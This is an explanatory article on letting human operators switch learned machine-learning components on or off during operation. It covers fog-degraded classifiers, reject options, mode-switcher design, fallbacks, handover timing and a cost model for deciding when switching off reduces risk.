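# Human Control over Enabling and Disabling Machine-Learning Components During Operation

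## What it means to switch a learned component on or off

Many machines and information systems contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing it as explicit rules. Some of these systems let a person turn the component off while the rest keeps working, and turn it on again later. Designers offer this control as a safety measure, so that when the component stops being reliable, the person can turn it off and the system can carry on by other means.

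A harbour workboat has a forward camera that feeds a classifier, a learned component that assigns each input to a category, in this case "obstacle" or "no obstacle". The autopilot slows or turns when an obstacle lies ahead. In fog, the boat passes a buoy that was never marked on the screen, so the skipper turns the classifier off, takes the wheel, slows down and sends a deckhand to the bow to look and listen. The engine, steering, radio and radar all keep working. The skipper is the operator, meaning the person or team with authority to switch the component on or off while the system runs. The deckhand is the fallback, meaning whatever does the component's job when it is off. A fallback can also be a simpler program, a restricted way of operating, or nothing. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), a study of remotely supervised ships, uses the term more narrowly for a predefined degraded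 mode that begins with an alert and lasts until the operator takes manual control or the alert clears.

The classifier can go wrong in two ways. A miss is a real obstacle that it fails to flag. A false alert is a flag with nothing behind it, such as a patch of glare that stops the boat in open water. Fog mainly produces misses, and the effect is large. Chaar and Weidl (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling*, trained an object detector on 8,100 clear street images and tested it on images to which they had added artificial fog. They used a formula from atmospheric optics:

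I_fog = I · e^(−βD) + A · (1 − e^(−βD))

Here I is a pixel's brightness in clear air, D is the distance to the object, A is the brightness of the fog and β is its density. At the heaviest setting, β = 0.12, the pixel for an object 20 metres away is a blend of about 9% the object's clear-air brightness and 91% white fog. The detector found 36.3% of the objects in clear air, which is already low, 27.6% in light fog and 7.6% in the heaviest fog.

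In tests of a detector for small drones, *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) traced the loss of detections to falling confidence. Fog reduces contrast, which lowers a detection's confidence score until it is too low for the detector to report it. The steepest single drop came with the lightest fog and accounted for about a third of the total loss. The operator sees fewer detections on the display and no sign that any are missing.

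Fog is an example of distribution shift, a change that makes current inputs, or their relation to the right answers, differ from the training data. Fog changes the inputs but not the right answers, since a buoy in fog is still an obstacle. When a hospital introduces a better treatment, patients may arrive with the same measurements as before, but those measurements no longer predict the same outcomes. Either change can put a component outside its operating conditions, the circumstances for which its makers designed and tested it.

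The workboat is invented, but closely similar cases have occurred on the road. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a report by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, lists nine incidents, one of them fatal, involving Tesla's camera-only driver assistance. In the crashes investigators reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact, so the drivers had little or no warning.

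### Four conditions

A control counts as a switch for a learned component when the operator can remove the component separately from the rest of the system, the system keeps running without it, and a person makes the decision and can later reverse it.

Turning off a learned component while the rest of the system keeps running can be difficult. If the workboat's speed controller needs a fresh obstacle map every tenth of a second and halts without one, turning off the classifier also stops the boat. Some car makers provide a separate control and ask drivers to use it. In the 2020 manual for its EyeSight camera system, Subaru tells drivers to turn off the pre-collision braking system in several situations, including when an object obstructs the cameras' view. Subaru does not say in the manual whether the recognition software is learned, but the control would work the same way in either case.

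To keep running, a system must continue to do some useful part of its job, perhaps more slowly. Automatic emergency braking in Tesla's Model S is a borderline case. The car can drive without it, but the driver must shift into Park to disable it, and it turns back on at the next start, according to *Collision Avoidance Assist*, a page of Tesla's owner's manual. A driver who meets fog at speed therefore has to stop before disabling it.

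Requiring a person to decide excludes some proposals that otherwise look identical. *War Elephants* (2024), a paper on combat AI, calls for operators who can disable AI functions altogether or change to rule-based systems, but it allows the operator to be either a human or an AI proxy. If the operator is a proxy, one program is supervising another, and evidence about human judgement no longer applies.

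Switching a component off differs from retiring it because it can be reversed. This also affects how certain the operator needs to be. A skipper who can restore the classifier in a second can act on a suspicion, since the only harm from a mistake is what happens while the classifier is off. That harm may still be serious if the lookout misses something the camera would have caught.

### Neighbouring controls

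The term "off switch" often refers to a control that shuts down the whole system, such as an emergency stop that cuts the workboat's engine. Such a control helps when stopping leads to a safe state, in which no unacceptable harm can follow if nothing more is done. A car halted well off the road may be in a safe state. An aircraft that loses all its equipment in flight is not, and a boat adrift in a shipping lane may not be. Switching off a single component matters most in systems like the aircraft and the boat, when the operator distrusts that component but still needs the rest of the system.

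Overriding a single output leaves the component on. For example, Tesla's automatic braking releases the brakes if the driver turns the wheel sharply or accelerates hard while it is acting, but the same software stays active for the next obstacle. An override suits an isolated error. If fog causes a series of errors, the driver would have to catch each one separately, and when the software misses an obstacle, there is no braking to override.

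An operator can also change the alert threshold, the score above which the classifier reports an obstacle. If the skipper lowers it from 0.5 to 0.2, the classifier will again report some of the obstacles whose scores fog had pushed below the threshold, but it will also give more false alerts from waves and glare. The skipper is still relying on the classifier after this change. However, setting the threshold higher than any score the classifier can produce stops all alerts, which in effect switches it off. The display would still read "on", which could mislead whoever takes the next watch.

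In other designs a program does the switching. *ARCHES* (2026) describes a mobile-phone network in which software selects either a learned or a conventional signal-processing method for each short time slot. The conventional method runs at start-up and whenever the controlling software fails. Engineers wrote the switching policy beforehand, but no person takes part in each decision.

### Classifiers that reject their own uncertain cases

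The neighbour with the longest theory behind it is the reject option, which lets a classifier return no answer. Researchers have studied it since 1970, as Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, recount in their survey. Such a model has two parts. A predictor h proposes a category for an input x, and a rejector r judges whether the proposal is good enough to use. In a common version, which appears in *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), the rejector looks at the highest probability that the predictor gives to any category and compares it with a threshold t:

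m(x) = h(x) if max π_i(x) ≥ t, and otherwise "reject"

where π_i(x) is the estimated probability of category i. With t = 0.8, a picture that scores 0.55 for "obstacle" and 0.45 for "no obstacle" produces no answer.

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two grounds for rejection. Ambiguity rejection applies when the model cannot determine the right relation between input and answer, for instance because two categories overlap. Novelty rejection applies when an input is too unlike the training data. Fog can cause both problems, because foggy pictures are new to a detector trained in clear air, and a buoy and a wave may look the same in dense fog. More training data can reduce the novelty but cannot restore detail that the fog has hidden. Chaar and Weidl's results fit this account. Training on the heaviest fog raised the share of objects detected in it from 7.6% to 23.2%, but the detector still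 missed more than three quarters of them.

Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues extend the idea from a single model to the system around it in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*. A fail-controlled classifier can be right, be wrong or omit its output, and an omission triggers another safeguard. If a road-sign classifier omits its output, the car might use map data or alert the driver. On a railway, several omissions in a row might cause the train to stop.

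They compare the fail-controlled classifier with an ordinary one that is right with probability α and wrong with probability ε, where α + ε = 1. The fail-controlled version omits a share φ of all outputs, of which φ_m would have been errors and φ_c would have been correct. This leaves an error of ε − φ_m and an accuracy of α − φ_c. Accuracy over all inputs cannot rise, because the method only removes answers. An ideal version would omit every error and nothing else.

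Their experiments show how far practice can fall short of that ideal. In one, the researchers trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to detect attacks on a computer network. They kept three types of attack out of the training data, and these made up 20% of the test cases. A surrounding program withheld an output if a simpler model classified the input as unfamiliar or if the forest's confidence was low. Errors fell from 12.33% to 2.25% of all cases, but the program withheld 24.45% of the answers, and only 41% of those would have been wrong. Out of 10,000 cases, then, it prevented about 1,010 errors and withheld about 1,440 correct answers. Another test, on data from a metro train's air system, came close to the ideal. Errors fell from 12.57% to 0.13%, and more than 99% of the withheld answers would have been wrong.

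Rejection is narrower than the skipper's decision because it applies to one input at a time and leaves the component in service. It also usually happens faster than a person could follow. It cannot always replace the skipper, however. Zoppi and colleagues warn that classifiers may be highly confident about inputs far from their training data, in which case a confidence threshold lets the error through. And when an object detector misses a buoy, there is no output to reject, so the system has to recognise from the whole picture that visibility is poor. The two controls can work together, with the program withholding doubtful answers and the skipper switching off the classifier when all of them are doubtful.

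### Cases at the edge of the definition

A clinician who stops reading a program's alerts but leaves them on has not switched anything off. The alerts still interrupt, and the colleague on the next shift still receives them. The hospital's records show a component in use, although this clinician has already fallen back on unaided judgement. If the alerts would have helped, this is disuse, the failure to rely on beneficial automation. If nearly all of them are false, ignoring them may be reasonable. A log of switch positions would not record either case, so counting how often people turn a component off can understate how often they have stopped using it.

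A committee that takes days to suspend a model meets the definition if it can also reinstate the model, because the operator may be a team and none of the four conditions sets a time limit. Hospitals can work this way, and one in Michigan suspended a model that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Whether such a control protects anyone depends on how quickly harm occurs. A model that scores 200 patients a day will score another 1,000 during five days of deliberation. That delay may be tolerable if clinicians already know about the doubts and check each score, but on the workboat it would make the control useless.

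Moving a learned component from active to advisory mode is better described as reducing its role than as switching it off. In active mode, a ship's autopilot acts on the classifier's output. In advisory mode, the crew sees the output and decides what to do. The classifier no longer controls the steering, but it still influences the crew. For example, a lookout who glances at an empty screen may search the water less carefully. Shadow mode, in which the system only records the output, does count as off because the output reaches neither the autopilot nor the crew.

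There can be good reason to stop at the reduction. *MGN 369 MF Amendment 1*, British guidance on navigation in restricted visibility, quotes the international rule that every vessel must keep a lookout by sight, by hearing and by all available means appropriate to the circumstances. A camera that detects only some obstacles may be one of those means. A skipper could keep its detections on the screen as extra warnings and tell the deckhand not to take an empty screen as evidence that the water is clear.

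### Origin in software engineering

An architect can design an AI component so that people can switch it off at run time or change it from making decisions to making suggestions, according to *Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021). The paper reports on interviews with 21 scientists and engineers at Australia's national science agency about how they put ethical principles into practice. From the interviews, the researchers concluded that using AI is a major decision in the design of a system.

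That last statement is the researchers' own, and the quotations around it describe related but different controls. One interviewee said that clinicians could send a patient to the next stage of review even if the system had not flagged the patient as high risk, which overrides a single output. Another, who worked with drones, asked what happens when a remote pilot flicks the switch to disable the system and nothing happens, for instance because the radio link has failed. This is a failed attempt to shut down the whole system. All 21 interviewees worked for one organisation, most of them on research projects. The study is good evidence that engineers were thinking about this kind of human control by 2021. It did not examine whether operators use a component switch well, or whether using one prevents harm.

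The study's list of design patterns has separate entries for switching AI on or off and for changing who decides. In *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) combined both under the name "AI mode switcher", a pattern that defers the choice to "execution time" (*Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, 2022). They use some terms differently from common usage. Their "kill switch" shuts down the AI component, whereas many engineers would expect it to stop the whole machine, and their "fallback" returns the system to its state before an AI decision. They also note the drawback that the benefit of the switch depends on the quality of the non-AI component that takes over, which applies to the skipper in the fog as well.

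## How the control is built

### The AI mode switcher

A design pattern is a reusable solution to a common problem in software engineering. *AI Mode Switcher*, an entry in the online catalogue of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes the AI mode switcher pattern most fully. CSIRO presents the pattern as a way to support human autonomy by letting users activate and deactivate the AI component efficiently when they need to. It lists human-centred values, privacy and security, and contestability as the pattern's principles, but not reliability and safety, which is a separate principle in Australia's AI ethics framework. The switch makes people safer only if the rest of the design supports their choice to turn the component on or off.

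*Certified control for train sign classification* (Roßbach and Leuschel, 2025) concerns a shunting locomotive, which moves wagons around a rail yard. A learned perception system detects obstacles and classifies signs, and a conventional steering program decides how the locomotive moves. Suppose its builders add a mode switcher that lets the driver turn the obstacle classifier on or off immediately. While the classifier is on, a human expert can approve or override its decisions in critical situations before the locomotive acts on them. After the action, a fallback mechanism can return the system to its earlier state. This works badly if the locomotive has already passed a stop sign, because a physical movement is harder to reverse than a database entry. The driver can also report a bad decision or a near miss through what CSIRO calls a recourse channel.

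The pattern also has a built-in guard that lets the component run only under conditions the designers set in advance. CSIRO's examples are the domain of use and the limits of the component's competence, while *Responsible-AI-by-Design* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) refers to predefined risk categories. On the locomotive, the guard might allow activation only in daylight, at up to 5 metres per second and with at least 100 metres of visibility. If the driver presses the button in thick fog, the classifier stays off and the display shows why.

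UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers car systems that help a driver with steering and speed, requires a guard of this type. Such a system may start assisting only if the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened, the car can monitor the driver's attention, the other required safety systems work, and the system has detected neither a safety-relevant failure nor a breach of its own operating limits. The rules apply to a whole driver-assistance system rather than a single classifier, but they specify many design choices that the pattern leaves open.

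The US National Academies warn in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) that a guard that checks whether a system is within its operating conditions will make errors of its own if it relies on a learned component. If the guard judges fog from the classifier's own camera, both may fail at the same time. A separate visibility meter avoids this shared weakness but can also give wrong readings. UNECE addresses the problem partly by requiring manufacturers to document every declared limit that the system cannot detect and to justify why this does not make the system unsafe.

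CSIRO lists three known uses of this control. Drivers can enable or disable several features of Tesla's Autopilot. Human safety drivers can override Waymo's self-driving system, and a staff member on Baidu's autonomous minibus can switch to manual driving by braking. Only the Tesla example clearly involves switching parts of a system separately, since the other two remove or override the automated driving as a whole. Waymo's driverless cars have no safety driver to override the system.

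The examples show that the idea is in use, but they are weak evidence that it works. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* is based on a review of 205 academic items and 69 from companies, governments and other practitioners, with some known uses added through a manual search. This method finds designs that people have described or built, but does not compare accidents with and without them.

CSIRO lists two drawbacks of the pattern. It depends on the quality of the non-AI parts, and real-time or near-real-time systems may perform worse if the operator keeps switching the component on and off. CSIRO does not explain the second drawback, but a likely reason is that the system needs time to settle after each switch. If a machine takes four seconds to settle and its operator switches every five seconds, it spends four fifths of its time in transition.

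### Where to cut the component off

The locomotive's builders can block the classifier's input, discard its output or withdraw its authority to act. Blocking the input makes sense when the camera data are the concern, for example when an intruder may have tampered with the feed. But the classifier may keep producing answers without a picture. Many classifiers turn any array of numbers into probabilities that add up to one, so a black frame could be classified as "no obstacle" with 90% confidence.

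When the output is discarded, the classifier keeps running, but a gate blocks its results from the rest of the system. Engineers can still record the results, and the driver can restore the classifier almost immediately. The mobile-phone system in *ARCHES* works this way. Later stages of signal processing always read from the same place in memory, and the switch determines whether the learned or the conventional method supplies the data there, so those stages need no changes when the source changes. *RoboNeuron* (2025) does something similar for robots. Its learned models all take an image and return a list of numbers that describes a movement, so engineers can swap models without changing the robot's other modules.

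Withdrawing authority means the brakes stop accepting the classifier's commands while the driver still sees its detections. The builders have to close every route from the classifier to the brakes. If the classifier also feeds a speed-planning program that can brake, it still affects the locomotive's movement after the driver has supposedly withdrawn its authority.

Designers therefore need a list of every program that reads the output, and a rule for what each one receives when the component is off. For the locomotive, the value should be "unknown", and the steering program should have a response to it. "No obstacle" would be the worst choice, because the steering program would treat the track as clear. Roßbach and Leuschel describe a suitable response for signs. The steering program has a map of the yard, so it knows where a sign must be. If the classifier reports none there, the program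 can apply the emergency brake or act as if the sign showed "stop". With the sign classifier off, however, this rule would stop the locomotive at every sign on the map, so the driver would need a way to enter what each sign shows.

One safety feature can also depend on another. In some cars, switching off stability control, which helps to prevent skids, also deactivates automatic emergency braking. A 2026 proposal in *UN R152*, an entry on the vehicle-rules website GlobalAutoRegs, would require the driver to take at least two deliberate actions in that case. The extra step may prevent drivers from turning off emergency braking by accident, but switching off stability control would still disable it.

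Lu and colleagues describe a more thorough separation, a sandbox in which the AI component runs in its own environment without access to the rest of the system. The drawback is that engineers must duplicate the hardware and software functions that the component needs.

### Keeping the fallback ready

A fallback can run all the time or start when the operator needs it. *ARCHES* supports both arrangements. In the first, the learned and conventional methods run in parallel, so both results are always available and engineers can compare them. In the second, only the selected method runs, and switching causes a delay of at least one time slot, or half a millisecond. Under good radio conditions, the learned method draws 15.8 watts more than the conventional one, and an operator who keeps it running while using the conventional results doesn't save that power. If the locomotive's conventional obstacle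 detector needed two seconds to start, there would be a much stronger reason to run both methods.

The fallback may have several layers. *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference* (2025) describes a main risk model with three fallback steps. If a group of input data becomes unavailable, a similar model trained without that group takes over. If all the other steps are unavailable, the system uses a model inside the main software. The number of models needed to cover every combination of missing data grows quickly. Three groups of data require six fallback models, one for each set of one or two surviving groups. With n groups the number is 2ⁿ − 2, or 1,022 for ten groups, so engineers have to choose which failures to build models for.

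These fallbacks respond to missing data. They would help less if the data still arrived but its meaning had changed, because a second model with similar training could make the same mistakes. When an operator switches off a component because of distribution shift, the fallback should depend on different sensors or different assumptions. In fog, for example, radar could serve a locomotive better than a second camera model.

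If a person is the fallback, that person has to stay attentive. UNECE's 2024 rules set time limits for prompting an inattentive driver. Above 10 km/h, the car must prompt the driver to hold the wheel after five seconds without hands on it. The prompt can come up to five seconds later if the car can confirm that the driver is watching the road. After five seconds of looking away, the car must prompt the driver to look back, and it must escalate that prompt within three more seconds. The car can detect where the driver's hands and eyes are, but UNECE acknowledges that the car cannot directly detect whether the driver is thinking about the road.

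Regulators have since relaxed part of this timetable by adopting amendments that let some systems skip hands-on requests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024). GlobalAutoRegs reports that when a UN working party considered a further draft in 2026, Norway's representative welcomed better driver monitoring but thought that more hands-off driving and more manoeuvres started by the car might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. It becomes less certain that the driver can take over at once as the system does more of the driving without the driver's hands on the wheel.

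### Handing over without a jump

Suppose the locomotive also has a learned speed controller. At the moment the driver switches it off, it commands 60% power, while the conventional controller would command 20%. An immediate change would jolt the wagons. Control engineers call a handover that avoids such a jump bumpless transfer. A simple version starts from the last command of the outgoing controller and removes the difference gradually:

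u(t) = u_new(t) + [u_old(t₀) − u_new(t₀)] · (1 − (t − t₀)/T)

Here t₀ is the moment of switching, T is the length of the handover, and u_old and u_new are the commands of the two controllers. With T = 4 seconds and a steady conventional command of 20%, power is 50% after one second, 40% after two and 20% after four. The formula uses only the learned controller's last command because blending the live commands of both controllers, though also smooth, would let the controller that the driver no longer trusts keep affecting the locomotive throughout the handover.

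When the locomotive has to stop, a braking command from the conventional controller or the driver should take effect immediately, without smoothing, even if the wagons jolt. UNECE makes a similar allowance in its rules on failures, which require the car to reduce its assistance gradually if it is safe to do so.

In a numerical example in *Finite-time and bumpless transfer control of asynchronously switched systems* (2024), bumpless transfer keeps the controller's output smooth. Without it, the output changes abruptly many times, which can damage circuit components.

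Some controllers also have a memory of recent events, and one that starts with an empty memory may give poor commands at first. *Data-driven stabilization of an oscillating flow with LTI controllers* (2024) deals with this in two steps. The researchers first start a complex controller and wait for the resulting disturbance to die away. They then use the signals from that period to set the memory of a simpler controller, so that switching to it is nearly seamless. A fallback that has been reading the same sensors all along would already have this history.

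A system can switch rapidly back and forth between controllers even when each handover is smooth. In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), one learned controller swings up a pole on a moving cart and another balances it. The researchers warn that careless switching can cause chattering, a fast oscillation that wears out motors and can destabilise the system. They obtained a satisfactory handover by making the system slower to leave a mode than to enter it and by widening the limits within which a controller could stay in charge. Their first rule, based on a mathematical analysis of stability, was too restrictive because the cart still had plenty of room to move on its track.

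A guard can use the same method. Suppose visibility in the yard reads 78, 83, 79, 84 and 77 metres in successive minutes. With a single limit of 80 metres, the guard would change its decision four times. If it withdraws permission below 80 metres and restores it only above 100, it withdraws permission at the first reading and keeps it withdrawn. UNECE likewise requires manufacturers to prevent rapid changes between assisting and standing by. A person who switches by hand could face a similar delay before turning the component back on, but should be able to turn it off immediately.

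### Modes and permitted transitions

The table sets out one possible design for the locomotive's obstacle classifier. In all four modes the driver can still brake.

| Mode | What happens to the output | What the driver can do | What a program can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | It can apply the brakes and appears on the display | Change to advisory, shadow or off at any time | Change to shadow when the guard withdraws permission, or to off after a fault |
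| Advisory | It appears on the display only | Change to active if the guard permits; change to shadow or off at any time | Change to shadow when the guard withdraws permission, or to off after a fault |
| Shadow | It goes only into the log | Change to advisory if the guard permits; change to off at any time | Change to off after a fault |
| Off | There is none, because the classifier is not running | Change to shadow, unless someone has locked the classifier off | Nothing |

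The design lets the driver reduce the classifier's role in one step at any time but requires the driver to restore it in stages. A program can reduce the role but never increase it. Going through shadow mode gives the classifier time to start, and going through advisory mode lets the driver compare its detections with the view from the cab before the classifier controls the brakes again. A designer could let the guard move the classifier from active to advisory instead of shadow. The driver would then still see its correct detections, but might take an empty screen to mean that nothing is there.

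UNECE follows some of the same principles. The driver must be able to switch the system off at any time, and only a deliberate action by the driver can switch it on. After the driver switches it off, no other system may automatically take over continuous control of the car's movement. If the driver overrides speed assistance by braking harder than the system, it resumes only after a separate action, but if the driver overrides it by accelerating, it resumes without one. Braking may mean that the system has missed something, whereas accelerating more often means that the driver wants to go faster for a while.

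More than one person may have a reason to use the switch. A yard supervisor might turn off the classifier after a report of a cracked lens, and the driver, who sees only clear weather, might try to turn it back on. The lock in the table prevents the driver from doing so. Anyone on duty can reduce the classifier's role, but only the supervisor or a successor can remove the lock. Lu and colleagues suggest a way to check permission in a related pattern, in which a driver scans a credential to prove they can drive safely before using the vehicle.

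The display should show the mode the classifier is in, which may differ from the last button the driver pressed. If the light changes as soon as the driver presses "off", it can give false reassurance when the command never reaches the gate, so the gate itself should confirm the change. UNECE requires cars to show whether assistance is active or standing by and to warn early enough of an approaching limit. It also requires the dedicated controls to be easy to distinguish, for example by shape, colour or spacing.

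The best mode after a restart depends on which mistake is more dangerous. UNECE requires driver assistance to be off after each engine start, whatever the driver chose before, except when a stop-start system restarts the engine automatically. The driver must then decide again whether to use a system that needs supervision. Automatic emergency braking does the opposite and returns to its default status at each start. This makes sense because a driver may forget that the protection is off. Car-industry associations proposed to clarify the wording of this rule in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2023). The locomotive's classifier both assists and protects, so if it starts in the off mode, a prominent message and a low speed limit should remain until the driver chooses a mode.

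A useful log records the time, the old and new modes, who or what made the change, the reason, and the speed and visibility at that moment. It should also include the classifier version, attempts that the guard blocked, and commands that failed. Recording the seconds before and after each change matters in an accident. UNECE's definition of a safety-critical occurrence covers a collision only if the system is on at the time, so it excludes a crash one second after the driver switches the system off. The driver may have switched it off too late to help, and only the earlier record would show what the system was doing.

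### Observable states and the cost of transfer

International guidance describes these choices in more general terms. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024) requires a controllable system to be able to represent its state to a controller, and to accept and carry out instructions that change that state. The controller can be a person or another external agent, so the specification also covers switching by programs.

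ISO/IEC recommends that each state be meaningful for the system's purpose and last long enough for tests. It also recommends that qualified people be able to observe the state, for instance through logs, and that a defined set of operations lead into it. Shadow mode on the locomotive would meet the recommendation on observation if a technician could see that the classifier was running and that no output passed the gate. ISO/IEC notes that unidentified states can always exist because no one can determine all the possible outputs of a deep-learning model in advance.

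The specification distinguishes a safe state from a working state. In its example, a bank's AI system wrongly predicts that an applicant will not repay and blocks a loan. The system has failed to operate as specified, but it has not entered an unsafe state. The reverse can happen on the locomotive, where a classifier could perform exactly as specified while fog makes it dangerous to use. A display showing only "working normally" would not help the driver in that case.

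A state can change because of an outside instruction, a condition the system detects, or an external event. ISO/IEC separates conditions that are sufficient to cause a change from those that are only necessary. Good visibility is necessary for the locomotive's active mode, but the driver must also act to start it. A detected fault is sufficient to turn the classifier off. After the change begins, the system may need time to adapt to its new surroundings, as a car does when higher speed changes air resistance and stability.

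If a change fails, the specification allows the system to return to its original state and try again. This is reasonable when the driver is turning the classifier on, but when the driver is trying to turn it off, it leaves the distrusted classifier in control of the brakes. The locomotive therefore needs a second way to remove the classifier, such as a separate switch that cuts its power. ISO/IEC calls a system "out of control" when it is in an unsafe state and cannot receive or execute feasible instructions, with a break in communication as one possible cause. The drone engineer in the 2021 interviews was worried about this situation.

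Transferring control also has a cost. ISO/IEC defines the cost of control as the resources control uses, including time, space, energy and materials, together with its effects on the surroundings. Ideally, a transfer stays within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity, with little interruption to the system or the person taking over. The specification treats the consequences of a transfer and the estimation of its cost as separate topics. It also warns that there may be uncertainty on both sides during the transfer. For example, a driver may not know whether the classifier has released the brakes, and the steering program may have no confirmation that the driver is ready.

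### A timing example

For the locomotive, time is the cost that matters most. Suppose the guard has failed to detect fog and the classifier is still active. The locomotive moves at v = 5 metres per second, the driver can see D = 60 metres ahead, and the brakes slow the locomotive by a = 0.5 metres per second squared. An obstacle comes into view and the classifier misses it. The stopping distance is

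v² / 2a = 25 / 1 = 25 metres

This leaves 35 metres, which the locomotive covers in 7 seconds. Braking has to begin within that time.

Using the switch takes longer, 8 seconds in total. The driver needs 3 seconds to notice that the classifier has failed, 2 to decide what to do and 1 to operate the switch. The fallback, a conventional detector that can apply the brakes, then needs 2 seconds to start. By then the locomotive has travelled 40 metres and needs another 25 to stop. It hits the obstacle before it can stop, at about 2.2 metres per second (8 km/h).

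If the fallback were already running, the total would be 6 seconds and the locomotive would stop 5 metres short of the obstacle. Fog that reduced the view to 50 metres would remove that margin, because only 5 seconds would be available. The 3 seconds assumed for noticing is also optimistic, because the display shows nothing when the classifier misses an obstacle, so the driver has to see the obstacle and realise that the classifier has not reacted. A driver who sees the obstacle should pull the brake rather than use the switch. If noticing takes 3 seconds and pulling the brake takes 1 second, the locomotive stops after 45 metres, 15 metres short of the obstacle.

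The switch is therefore useful for removing the classifier before the next obstacle appears, but it cannot be relied on to correct a single misclassification. The driver has to use it while conditions are getting worse and there is still time to hand over. With these figures, the handover and the stop together need 65 metres. A guard that withdraws permission at 80 metres leaves 15 metres, or 3 seconds, for delays. Reducing speed helps more. At 4 metres per second, the locomotive needs 16 metres to stop, so a view of 60 metres leaves 11 seconds before it must brake. A driver who slows down at the first sign of fog and then switches off the classifier has time for the full 8-second sequence, even if an obstacle comes into view as it begins.

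## When switching off lowers the risk

A driver with enough time to use the switch still has to judge whether using it will help. The argument for switching off has three premises: that the component has become worse than it was, that the fallback is better under present conditions, and that changing to the fallback causes less harm than it prevents. The second premise is the most important, because if the fallback would now cause less harm, it hardly matters whether the component has deteriorated or was always poor. Deterioration matters in practice because somebody once judged the component good enough to install, and the operator needs a reason to think that this judgement no longer holds.

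### A ward with a learned alert

In a hypothetical hospital ward, a classifier reads patients' measurements and alerts the staff to a dangerous infection. The fallback is the staff's own observation, without alerts. There are 20 real cases in every 1,000 patient-days. The ward's managers decide that one miss does as much harm as 50 false alerts, so they count a false alert as 1 unit and a miss as 50. With M misses and F false alerts, the expected loss per 1,000 patient-days is

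L = 50 · M + F

The laboratory replaces an analyser, and the new machine reports slightly higher values for one blood marker. The classifier now classifies many healthy patients as infected. The staff judge mainly by looking at the patient, so they perform as before.

| Conditions | Classifier | Misses | False alerts | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | On | 3 | 80 | 230 |
| Normal | Off | 6 | 20 | 320 |
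| After the shift | On | 5 | 300 | 550 |
| After the shift | Off | 6 | 20 | 320 |

Keeping the classifier on benefits the ward by 90 units in normal conditions but harms it by 230 units after the shift.

The second result depends on how many false alerts a ward considers as bad as one miss. Even after the shift, the staff catch one more case with the classifier than without it, but they also get 280 extra false alerts. If a miss is worse than 280 false alerts, the classifier should stay on. In normal conditions, the classifier prevents three misses and adds 60 false alerts, so the break-even point is 20 false alerts per miss. The switch is therefore useful only to a ward that considers a miss as bad as somewhere between 20 and 280 false alerts. A ward below that range should never have turned the classifier on, and one above it should leave it on throughout.

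The figure of 280 also assumes that the staff keep reading the alerts. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, simulated a person who makes 100 decisions with optional advice from an AI system. In their model, unneeded advice makes the person less likely to follow the next piece, while advice that prevents a mistake makes them more likely to. The simulated person got 85% of decisions right with constant advice, 77% with none, and 91% with advice given only when it was likely to help. In a wider comparison at the same settings, selective advice beat constant advice by only three points, 86.6% to 83.6%. No people took part, so these results follow from the model's assumptions. But the advice in the model is always right, and false alerts would probably make people stop paying attention sooner. Suppose the ward's staff, after weeks of false alerts, ignore two real ones they would have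 acted on before. The ward then has 7 misses with the classifier on and 6 with it off, so switching off is better however the ward weighs false alerts against misses.

### Shifts that do little harm

Input data can change a great deal without making a model worse. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict which patients would die within 14 days, then tested it on records from each later half-year. Its performance hardly fell, but when they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with a growing share of other ages, performance clearly fell. An operator who switched off the first model because the data looked different would have lost its predictions with no benefit.

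The cause of a shift matters as well as its size. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, note that the same change in the data can come from a change in the population or from a fault in the software that prepares the inputs. They estimate both a model's current performance and the gain from repairing the fault. In tests with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved both estimates. On the ward, a technician who corrects for the new analyser's higher readings might bring the loss back to 230, which is 90 units lower than the loss from switching off.

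According to *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026), a moderate shift may distort only a model's probabilities, which engineers can correct by recalibration, while a severe shift may spoil its ranking of cases and require retraining. If recalibration brought the ward's classifier to 4 misses and 100 false alerts, the loss would be 300, slightly lower than with the classifier off. Switching it off could still make sense for the days or weeks that recalibration or retraining takes.

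A component can also become clearly worse and still be better left on. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) treats a shift as harmful when the model's expected loss rises too far above its normal level, and an alarm as a possible reason to stop using the model. This compares the model with its own past performance. Suppose the ward's loss with the classifier on rises from 230 to 300. A monitor could fairly raise an alarm at this 30% increase, but switching the classifier off would raise the loss to 320.

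### The fallback under the same conditions

Conditions that degrade the component may also degrade the fallback. Fog hides a buoy from the workboat's deckhand as well as from its camera, so the skipper has to compare how well each spots buoys in fog. The fallback's performance is usually harder to measure. A hospital can rerun a classifier on last year's records in an afternoon, but it cannot repeat last year's shifts to measure how well its nurses do without the classifier.

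The fallback's performance can vary within a day. If the ward has fewer staff at night and they miss 11 of 20 cases without alerts, the loss with the classifier off is 570, so even the shifted classifier is worth keeping on until morning.

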